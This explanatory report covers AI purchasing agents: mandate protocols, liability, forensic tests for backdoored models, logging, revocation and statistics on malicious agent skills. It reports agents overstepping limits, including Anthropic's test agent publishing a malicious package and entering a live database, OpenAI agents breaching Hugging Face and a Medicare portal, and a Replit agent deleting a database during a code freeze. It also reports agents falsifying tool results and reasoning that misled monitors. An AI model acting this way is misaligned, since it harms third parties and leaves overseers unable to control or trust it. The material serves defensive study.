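Companies have handed agents much of the paperwork for orders. Lemvigh-Müller, a Danish wholesaler of steel, plumbing and electrical goods, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. According to SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026), the wholesaler's agents read the suppliers' PDF confirmations, compare them with the original orders and update its records. Staff still handle the most complex orders. SAP sells the underlying technology, so its account is partly advertising.

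Agents also prepare payments. Coupa, which makes purchasing software, says its payment agent assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of live use. A person or a separate system still has to approve the release of the money, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

A few agents negotiate or buy. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites the software firm Pactum's claim that Walmart has used the firm's agents to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers. Amazon's marketplace for business software now offers purchasing agents. Customers set the budget, the permitted categories and the rules for referring a purchase to a person, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*, which summarises a report in Fortune.

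The boldest claims come from the US law firm Foley & Lardner, whose *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* says that Walmart's agents restock and re-route goods autonomously, and that agents at the freight company Flexport manage about 40% of its forwarding operations. These are not the companies' own statements, and "manage" doesn't specify how many bookings a person approved. By contrast, Guitar Center told Modern Retail that it still deals with suppliers through ordinary purchase orders and shipping notices.

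Purchases by corporate buyers' agents from outside suppliers are mostly at the pilot stage. In Singapore, HSBC and Mastercard have linked a multinational buyer, a procurement platform and an online supplier in a proof of concept, according to Glenbrook's *HSBC, Mastercard Pilot Agentic B2B Payments in Singapore*. In these examples, people tend to keep control of exceptions, large purchases and the final release of money, while routine steps go through without them.

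### Establishing whom an agent represents

The certificate on an internet connection can show the supplier which company's server sent a message, but not whether anyone at that company allowed the agent to order bearings. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a similar concern from the identity company iProov that an agent may prove it logged in with a valid passkey even though nobody has verified what its user wants it to do.

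Card networks can partly replace the missing administrator, because buyer and seller both already deal with them. Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 (Mastercard, 2026). A business gives its agent a credential and sets what it may buy and how much it may spend, and the service enforces these limits when the agent pays. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services this way. The merchant can identify the business behind the agent, but the credential doesn't show whether the model that chose the purchase has been poisoned.

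Shared standards are still in draft. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a framework for purchases by agents. The framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, which they don't routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The US standards institute NIST is working on more basic requirements for identifying an agent, distinguishing it from a person and establishing who delegated authority to it.

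### One purchase under signed mandates

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to give buyers, sellers and payment companies a common record of what an agent may do. The record consists of mandates, signed statements that authorise a purchase or a payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who signs and checks each one. If the buyer wants 2,000 bearings and won't be available to approve the final order, the purchase works as follows:

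1. The purchasing agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the three approved suppliers, the acceptable part numbers and the quantity. The payment mandate lists the permitted payees and a maximum of €50,000.
2. The buyer reads both on a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, and approves them. The software signs them and includes the purchasing agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
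3. The agent chooses a supplier. That supplier signs a checkout stating the exact goods and price, which commits it to fulfil the order.
4. The agent fills in two "closed" mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
5. The credential provider, which holds the buyer's payment details, checks the payment mandates against the limits and issues a payment token.
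6. The supplier checks that the hash matches its checkout and that the goods are within the limits. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. Both return signed receipts.

A buyer who is available approves the closed mandates directly, so the open ones are unnecessary. Ordinary code has to do the checking in either case. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every agent as a potential attacker.

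The protocol doesn't yet fit all of the pump maker's work. An open checkout mandate cannot cover two separate orders, so buying 1,200 bearings from one supplier and 800 from another would take two mandates. Manufacturers often buy parts on invoice, but the first version concentrates on cards and similar payment methods, with bank transfers planned for later. The specification also doesn't cover transferring a mandate from one purchasing agent to another, so agents have no standard way to pass on part of the buyer's authority.

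Whether one mandate can be used for several orders depends partly on the agent, which must not sign a second overlapping order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The pump maker should therefore have ordinary code hold the agent's signing key and enforce this rule, so that a compromised model cannot reach the key.

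### What the record proves in a dispute

| Document | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The buyer, or the agent's provider after the buyer approves | The limits, and which agent's key may use them |
| Checkout | The supplier | The exact goods and price on offer |
| Closed mandates | The purchasing agent | That the agent accepted this checkout and its payment |
| Receipts | The supplier and the payment processor | Whether each accepted or rejected the transaction |

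If the pump maker denied placing the order, the supplier could produce the mandates and the checkout, and an independent party could recompute the hashes to confirm that they belong together. If the supplier charged more than it had offered, the offer it signed would show the lower price. The record is weaker evidence of who approved the limits. When the agent's provider signs on the buyer's behalf, the supplier has to trust the provider's assurance that the buyer agreed. It also has to know that this employee is authorised to buy for the company.

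The mandates contain no proof that the bearings arrived. Stone (2026), in *VCAP-AP2*, proposes linking the mandates to separate evidence of delivery and settlement. AP2 does not specify how a dispute would proceed or how long each party must keep its records.

Version 0.2, which added purchases without the buyer present, came out in April 2026 and was still the current version in late August. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys, and the Alliance still has to take it through its standards process, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Many companies have announced support, but in July the website-analysis company Lumar (2026) rated adoption as "early pilots" and found no verified production use by a third party. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had to build their own test system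 for *Beyond the Mandate* because no complete public deployment was available.

### When an agent orders beyond its instructions

US agency law distinguishes actual authority, which a principal has given its agent, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's own words or conduct. Either can bind the principal. If a pump maker has paid for its human buyer's €80,000 orders for years and then privately limits the buyer to €50,000, another €80,000 order placed with a supplier that doesn't know about the limit will normally still bind the company.

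These rules apply to software mainly by analogy. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under these rules, the pump maker could not disown an order just because no employee had seen it.

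Courts elsewhere have also held companies to what their software did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades made by automated programs at about 250 times the market rate. The court examined what the programmer knew to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake. That test is harder to apply to a language model, since no programmer wrote the rule behind its choice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about a refund. Neither case involved one company's AI agent ordering goods from another company's agent.

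Who bears the loss from an excessive order therefore depends largely on what the supplier could see. Suppose US law governs the contract and the pump maker's agent orders 5,000 bearings instead of 2,000. If the limit existed only in the pump maker's systems and the order looked normal, the pump maker would probably have to pay. Under AP2, the supplier must check the mandate that contains the quantity, so a supplier that accepted an order for 5,000 could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's authority. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, and they should refuse a transaction that exceeds it.

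If the pump maker has to pay, it may try to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part. Foley & Lardner warns that standard AI contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. The pump maker would also have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the data, the configuration or its own lack of supervision. The firm advises manufacturers to write the agent's authority limits into the vendor contract and to require access to decision logs. The pump maker is in a weaker position still, because it downloaded its base model and may have no paid contract with the developer.

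### A valid order for the wrong supplier

A poisoned model can still favour one approved supplier without breaking any limit in the mandates. Suppose supplier A quotes €40,000 for the bearings, and supplier B, whose product page contains the trigger, quotes €41,600 for the same part and delivery date. If the agent chooses B, the buyer pays €1,600 too much, but every signature is genuine, every hash matches, and the record shows a properly authorised purchase.

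AP2 lists a similar problem, in which prompt injection leads an agent to make a poor purchase, and relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. Aviv and colleagues conclude that a purchase with valid signatures may not reflect the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. They cite an experiment by Debi and colleagues in which malicious content changed a shopping agent's product rankings despite signed mandates. Mandates fail to catch a backdoor for the same reason, since they record the agent's choice but not the material or the model that produced it.

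Asking the buyer to approve the final checkout would help little, because it shows B's price but not A's. The buyer also can't simply sign for "the best offer", because none of AP2's standard limits compares offers. Developers may define new limits, but the supplier checks the limits on goods, and B has no reason to look for a cheaper competitor. American Express has faced the same difficulty in planning how to protect cardholders against agents' errors. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims under this protection may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best".

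If B didn't know about the backdoor, the contract would probably stand and the pump maker would bear the extra cost. If B had arranged the backdoor, the pump maker might have a claim for fraud but would need evidence from outside the payment record.

For that evidence, the pump maker should first get the losing quotes directly from the suppliers and keep them. A single order at 4% above the lowest price proves little, because B may have a better record on quality. The pump maker also needs the exact text that the model read, including product pages, tool results and notes from memory. SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's technology chief, recommends being able to reconstruct an agent's inputs whenever it behaves abnormally.

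With the text, investigators can repeat the decision outside the live system and change one thing at a time.

| What the investigators run | Result that points to a backdoor |
|---|---|
| The same model and text, with passages of B's page removed in turn | The preference for B disappears with one harmless-looking phrase |
| The same model, with that phrase moved to A's page | The preference moves to A |
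| The original text, with a separately sourced model | The model usually chooses A |

Each test needs many runs because a model's output can vary. If the agent chose B in 19 of 20 runs with the phrase and in 2 of 20 without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the separately sourced comparison model also favoured B, investigators should look first for a hidden instruction or a false note in the text. The comparison model needs a different base model as well as different fine-tuning data, because two versions of one poisoned base model could share the backdoor.

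These tests could show that a phrase controls the choice, but not who planted the connection. To find that out, the pump maker would have to search the data vendor's traces for the phrase and identify who recorded the ones that contain it. If the phrase is not in any of the fine-tuning data, the connection more likely came from the base model, for which the available records are much sparser.

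## Detecting misuse and withdrawing authority

Spending limits cap the pump maker's monthly losses from a compromised purchasing agent, but the losses continue until somebody notices them and withdraws the agent's authority. The company therefore needs a record it can use to explain the agent's past actions and a quick way to withdraw credentials, including any that the agent has passed on.

### What the company has to record

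Suppose a buyer asks for 2,000 bearings and later finds that the company has ordered 2,400 from supplier B. The order cost €48,000, which is under the €50,000 limit, and B is an approved supplier. To trace the discrepancy, the company needs five things in its log.

| What to record | Entry for this order |
|---|---|
| Model version | The hash of the weights and the name of the fine-tuning run |
| Tool versions | The hash of each connector and of every tool description the model received |
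| Chain of delegation | Every person and agent from the buyer to the agent that placed the order |
| Inputs read | The full text the model received before the order, with the source of each passage |
| Permission used | The token's identifier, its limits and the rule that let the order through |

Without the hash of the weights, the company can't tell which of its fine-tuned versions placed the order. The log should also contain the text itself rather than a link to B's product page, because B can change the page the next day. The text will include competing quotes, so few employees should have access to the log.

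Dantuluri and Sundi list a tamper-evident log among their requirements, meaning one that nobody can alter unnoticed. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not provide one by default. A common way to build one is to compute a hash for each entry r that also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should copy the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes.

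Hashes cannot reveal an action that nobody logged, so the broker should write the log. The model should not contribute to it, because OpenAI's agents falsified some tool results during the Hugging Face intrusion.

Ibrahim and Li argue that no company can prevent all misuse, because agents find new tools and other agents as they work. They conclude that a company must be able to trace the agents' authority during the work and afterwards. They also want each agent to have its own identity, so that the log does not attribute an agent's order to the buyer.

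### Three explanations for one order

The record can help investigators distinguish a poisoned model, a prompt injection and an over-broad permission.

| Evidence | Poisoned model | Prompt injection | Over-broad permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs read | A harmless-looking phrase on B's page | A sentence telling AI systems to order 2,400 | Perhaps nothing unusual |
| Chain of delegation | As the buyer approved | As the buyer approved | The quotation agent placed the order |
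| Permission used | Fits the task | Fits the task | Covers orders, though the buyer allowed only price enquiries |
| Same text, separately sourced model | Usually orders 2,000 | May also order 2,400 | Does not settle the matter |

An overly broad permission explains how the order got through, but not why an agent proposed it. The quotation agent may also have read an injected sentence, or its model may be poisoned. The pump maker should narrow the permission at once and keep looking for the cause.

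Investigators will not be able to resolve some cases. If the trigger is something ordinary, such as B's company name, it will not stand out in the text, and investigators cannot remove it without changing the task. An attacker could also combine poisoning and injection by training a model to obey instructions from one supplier and ignore everyone else's. A single order for the wrong quantity may just be a mistake. If the pump maker rented its model, the provider might have replaced the version that placed the order, leaving investigators nothing to test.

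The model's explanation of why it placed the order may be unreliable, whether investigators ask for it afterwards or take it from the reasoning the model wrote at the time. Anthropic relied on such written reasoning in its first report on an agent that attacked real companies, and later revised its explanation.

### A malicious package that was online for an hour

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agent found a document telling the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It registered an account on PyPI, the public registry, and published malicious code under the package's name.

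The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. In a fuller account in September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in closed environments to look for malware. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users the package would have reached. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database, which removing the package could not undo. The agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

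PyPI caught the package quickly, but Anthropic did not know that its agent had published it. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and by the next day had found three incidents involving different models. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything. Anthropic's July report dates the earliest incident to April but gives no date for the package, so it is unknown how long Anthropic took to discover what its agent had done.

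The July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among those transcripts, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

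In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because they often said so in their written reasoning. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning. Its researchers had edited the evidence at chosen points in the Mythos 5 transcript and rerun the model from there. When they added clearer signs of a real network just before the agent committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged that the network was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The agent still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. The upload stopped only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet, and even then the agent looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

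The pump maker could run the same kind of replay test on a suspicious order. Anthropic warns that replays are imperfect, because simulated tool results differ from real ones and a model may continue harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript. Anthropic still has more confidence in written reasoning and answers to questions than in replays, since researchers have more experience interpreting them. But in this case the answers contradicted one another, and admissions of possible harm were about twice as common (27% against 13%) when the model was told that its answer was private.

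Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents examined but missed the package, because the agent's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says its new monitors that block actions as they happen catch this behaviour reliably. For the pump maker, an alert triggered by actions, such as the purchasing agent opening an account with an outside service, would be less vulnerable to misleading reasoning.

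### From the Medicare portal to an unread email

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date, Australian time | Event | Days since the access |
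|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI told the agency that its model had used the public interface to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader network compromise. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed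 to detect the breach.

OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review of past agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. An internal alert about that intrusion came on 19 July, about a week after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare access in its records from the start, but nobody had looked for it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

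OpenAI chose to wait the remaining 29 days before the email. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that waiting was a mistake. He agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email, which went to an inbox for tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

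In both incidents, the company running the agent held the evidence, while the organisations the agent entered saw little or nothing. Neither incident involved a poisoned model or a stolen delegation, as far as the published accounts show, but the pump maker could be similarly exposed. If the quotation agent misused the pump maker's contracts, the software firm that runs it would probably be the only party able to notice. The pump maker should agree with the firm in advance how soon it must report an incident, and to which staffed address.

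### What to do first

When the pump maker suspects its purchasing agent, it should act in this order:

1. Stop new actions. The broker refuses every call from the agent and its sub-agents, including tasks already waiting to run.
2. Revoke the agent's token and every token derived from it.
3. Replace any other credentials the agent could have read, such as passwords for suppliers' websites.
4. Isolate the model version. No other agent may use it, but the company keeps a copy, along with the agent's memory and logs.
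5. Review everything that the version and its tokens did, from the earliest date on which the problem could have begun.

A message telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. In replays of the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

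Revoking derived tokens requires identifying them. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens can be narrowed without contacting the issuer, so the pump maker may have no list of the narrowed tokens. But each one still contains the original's identifier, so a server can reject them all by rejecting that identifier. With token exchange, the login service has to record which token it received for each one it issued. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker passes a revocation down the chain, and in their tests it rejected a token derived from a revoked one.

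Passwords are changed after tokens are revoked, because an agent that is still running could read the new passwords. Revocation does not undo actions the agent has already completed. The pump maker would have to telephone supplier B to cancel the order for bearings, and under the rules on apparent authority B might not have to agree.

### Short expiry or a central check

A server that checks tokens offline verifies the signature, limits and expiry time without contacting the login service. This is fast and works during a network failure, but the server cannot detect that the company has withdrawn a token, so it accepts the token until it expires. Ibrahim and Li instead keep each delegation in a central store that the system consults at every request. Deleting a delegation from the store ends the agent's access at its next request.

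Suppose an attacker controls the purchasing agent and copies 20 documents a minute from a large archive. The agent normally makes 6,000 tool calls in an eight-hour day. The table compares the damage done after the company withdraws the token with how many times the system must contact the login service on a normal day.

| Method | Longest use after withdrawal | Most documents copied in that time | Contacts with the login service per day |
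|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour token, checked offline | 24 hours | 28,800 | 1 |
| One-hour token, checked offline | 1 hour | 1,200 | 8 |
| Five-minute token, checked offline | 5 minutes | 100 | 96 |
| Central check at every call | None | 0 | 6,000 |

If the company withdraws the token at a random moment in its life, the average damage is half the maximum. The login service must also refuse to renew the token, or the attacker will obtain another.

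Central checking makes every call depend on one service. A ten-minute outage would stop all the agent's work until the service recovered, but would probably not affect an agent with a one-hour token. Servers can cache central answers briefly to reduce the load, but a revoked token then keeps working until the cached answer expires. The pump maker could check orders, payments and contracts centrally and use five-minute tokens for catalogue searches. A supplier's server may not be able to consult the pump maker's login service, so tokens for use outside the company should expire quickly.

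These differences matter only once somebody has noticed the misuse. At 20 documents a minute, an attacker could copy about 1.6 million documents in 54 days undetected, which is how long OpenAI took to document the Medicare access. Reducing the token's expiry time from an hour to five minutes would prevent the copying of at most 1,100 further documents.

### Why there may be no patch for a poisoned model

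A developer can usually fix a fault in a program by finding and correcting the faulty lines and sending customers a new version, but a backdoor is spread across a model's weights, and further training may weaken it without removing it. Even a developer with all the training records may not find the source of a behaviour. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in the package incident and found no definitive root cause, even though the incident did not involve poisoning and no attacker was trying to hide the cause. In a simulation of the incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

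Restoring an earlier version works only if that version predates the poisoning. Suppose the pump maker fine-tuned version 1 on its own traces and version 2 on the vendor's traces as well. Once investigators know the trigger phrase, they can try it on the downloaded base model and on both versions. If the base model reacts, every version is suspect. If only version 2 reacts, the vendor's traces are the likely source, and version 1 may be usable. Version 1 could still be unsafe, because the base model could contain a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, or an attacker may have planted a second trigger that nobody has found.

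The company also has to find copies and descendants of the poisoned model, using hashes, bills of materials and lineage tests. It needs to check models trained on the poisoned model's outputs too. A lineage test that compares weights may miss these, because they need not share any weights with the poisoned model. The company should also check the purchasing agent's memory, since notes that the poisoned model wrote will still be there when a new model takes over.

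In the meantime, the scaffolding could delete the known phrase from everything the agent reads, but similar phrases may activate the same backdoor. It is safer to fine-tune a separately sourced base model on traces the company trusts, and have human buyers place the orders until the new model is ready.

### What official guidance asks for

In a roundup of incidents from the third quarter of 2026, OWASP warned that prompt instructions cannot reliably contain an agent. According to SC Media's summary, published in partnership with OWASP, OWASP also recommends stronger network isolation, narrowly scoped credentials, control over who may publish software, and monitoring of what agents do. OWASP cannot enforce these recommendations. NIST is still developing its requirements for identifying agents, which logging and revocation depend on.

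The requirements in the MCP authorisation rules apply only to software that follows the standard. Reporting an incident to those affected is also largely left to the companies involved. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions". The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Until such rules exist, the pump maker will have to specify in its contracts how long the quotation agent's operator keeps logs, how soon it reports misuse, and how quickly it stops using a token that the pump maker has withdrawn.

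## Estimating how often these incidents occur

The pump maker cannot afford every check on its purchasing agent, so it wants to know which attacks are common. Much of the apparent disagreement among published figures comes from differences in what each study counted and what it divided by. One audit classed 12% of the skills on a marketplace as malicious, another classed 0.4%, and OWASP's summaries of major incidents in 2026 mention no poisoned models.

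### What to count and what to divide by

An attack can fail at several stages. Users may never install a malicious skill, or a company may install it on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing. A thief may copy a password and never use it. Estimates can therefore differ greatly depending on whether a study counts malicious components, installations, successful break-ins or losses.

Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills. One attacker uploads 500 copies of a password stealer under different names, and two people install each copy. Another attacker alters a single popular skill that has 50,000 users. The first attack is 500 times as large by number of malicious skills (5% of the marketplace against 0.01%), but the second is 50 times as large by number of installations (50,000 against 1,000).

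A count of losses will also include cases without an attacker. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) mentions a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

The denominator matters just as much. Suppose that one agent task in 10,000 goes wrong because of a prompt injection, and that a company's agent performs 100 tasks on each of 250 working days. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is

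1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

"0.01% of tasks" and "92% of companies" could thus describe the same situation. The calculation assumes incidents occur at random. If attackers concentrate on a few companies, the share of tasks affected stays the same but the share of companies affected falls.

The pump maker would most like to know the yearly chance that a company of its size loses money to each kind of attack. The studies below measure other things, most often the share of a marketplace's components that a security firm considers malicious or unsafe.

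### Confirmed cases of poisoned models

OWASP's summaries of its incident round-ups for the first three quarters of 2026 describe no case of a company losing data or money because someone deliberately planted a backdoor in its agent's weights or training data. Such a case would be the most direct evidence that model poisoning is a present danger. For the third quarter, SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* lists three main incidents: the Hugging Face intrusion, the Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma worms, and the malicious package that Anthropic's agent published. As far as the published accounts show, none involved a deliberately poisoned model.

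OWASP describes its second-quarter round-up as six selected cases in which ordinary inputs or delegated access created a security problem. In the first quarter, according to SC Media, OWASP's researchers saw attackers exploiting weak identity checks, the software that coordinates agents, and connected supply chains, instead of concentrating on the models. Neither description mentions model poisoning, but this is limited evidence that none occurred. OWASP selects the cases and says its first-quarter report is not exhaustive, so the round-ups could easily omit a smaller or less public case.

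Reports of "malicious models" often concern ordinary malicious code packed into a model file, so the number of files a repository's scanner flags does not show how many models are backdoored. An attack that would also succeed on a clean model, such as one that uses a malicious skill, is not evidence of model poisoning.

OWASP (2026) ranked data and model poisoning fifth in its latest list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, published in August. That rank does not show that anyone has found a poisoned agent in use, because a vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of each risk's score, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by the security vendor Invicti (2026). The rest of the score came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. Invicti does not report how many of these involved poisoning.

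A public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, sorts more than 7,000 entries by OWASP category. Counting its entries on poisoning would not give a rate, because the index covers only publicly disclosed incidents and has no total number of agents to divide by.

A real case might never reach such a list. Few companies are likely to replay a single odd order with a second model to look for a backdoor. If the purchasing agent paid one supplier 4% too much, the pump maker might not notice.

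Attackers have easier methods than poisoning a model's weights. In the largest campaign on the ClawHub marketplace, skills told users to install a "required" program that was malware. This method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works whatever model the victim uses. Poisoned weights have therefore probably caused fewer incidents than malicious skills so far, but we cannot tell how many fewer from the absence of confirmed cases.

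### What an audit of 300 models would show

A null result becomes more informative when someone has examined a known number of models. Suppose an auditor picks 300 models at random from a repository, tests each one and finds no backdoor. If q is the share of models that have a backdoor and s is the share of backdoors that the test catches, the chance of finding none in n models is

(1 − s·q)ⁿ.

The usual upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. If more models than that were poisoned, the auditor would have found at least one backdoor more than 95% of the time. Solving for q gives

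q(max) = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3 / (n·s).

With 300 models and a perfect test, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. No test is perfect, so the auditor has to allow for missed backdoors.

| Share of backdoors the test catches | Upper bound after 300 models with no finding |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 87%, the rate for Microsoft's scanner on its own test models | 1.1% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 99% |

The audit in the last row provides almost no information, because even if nearly every model were poisoned, the auditor would still have a 5% chance of finding no backdoor. Nobody has measured how often Microsoft's scanner detects a backdoor that makes a purchasing agent favour one supplier, so it is unclear which row applies to the pump maker.

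The bound is also an upper limit rather than an estimate, so "at most 5%" is compatible with one poisoned model in a million. To lower the bound to 0.1%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 models with a perfect test, or 15,000 with a test that catches one backdoor in five.

The choice of models affects the result too. An auditor who checked only the 300 most downloaded models would learn little about the obscure compressed copies that many customers use. If all 300 were fine-tuned versions of ten base models, the auditor would have only ten independent chances to find a backdoor that came from pretraining.

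### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Skills are much easier to examine than weights because people can read their instructions and code. Most of the available counts come from ClawHub, the marketplace for skills used by the OpenClaw agent. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the site and classed 341 (12%) as malicious. An OpenClaw agent worked on the audit, and a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

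Of the 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Without that campaign, the result would have been 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A user who picked a skill at random had a 12% chance of getting a malicious one, but that figure mostly reflects how many copies one group uploaded, so it does not measure the share of publishers who were criminals.

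VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, found a similar concentration, with 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub user. Some of these may be among Koi's 341, so adding the two figures could count some skills twice.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but their share had fallen to about 7.7% because the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The problem could therefore appear to be worsening or improving, depending on whether one reports the count or the share.

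Later studies found much smaller shares. SpiderRating, in *State of MCP Security 2026*, examined 10,198 OpenClaw skills, flagged 552 and confirmed 42 as malicious. The antivirus company ESET looked beyond ClawHub at roughly 900,000 skills and considered about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

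| Study | Skills examined | Flagged or suspicious | Classed as malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | Not given | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | Not given | 824 | About 7.7% |
| SpiderRating, 2026 | 10,198 | 552 | 42 | 0.4% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | About 25,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |

Koi and SpiderRating examined about the same number of skills on the same marketplace, yet Koi's count of malicious ones is almost 20 times as high. Timing may explain much of the difference, because ClawHub began screening skills and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious after the February findings, so a later scan would find fewer. The two firms may also have set different standards for calling a skill malicious. Only 8% of the skills that SpiderRating flagged turned out to be malicious, so a study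 that counted every flagged skill as malicious would have reported a count 13 times as high.

Bitdefender, another antivirus company, reported the highest share. According to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, it found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first few weeks. At the low end, *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, scanned an older copy of ClawHub, removed duplicates and confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. Removing duplicates helps in estimating how many distinct attacks exist, but makes it harder to estimate how likely a user is to come across one.

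An even larger figure, 36.8%, is the share of scanned skills in which the security company Snyk found at least one security flaw (1,467 skills). It found a critical flaw in 13.4%. Both percentages include skills whose honest developers carelessly left passwords in the code, which makes a skill unsafe to install but is not an attack.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the new screening checks had not blocked. Five is a minimum, because Unit 42 could count only the skills it recognised as malicious.

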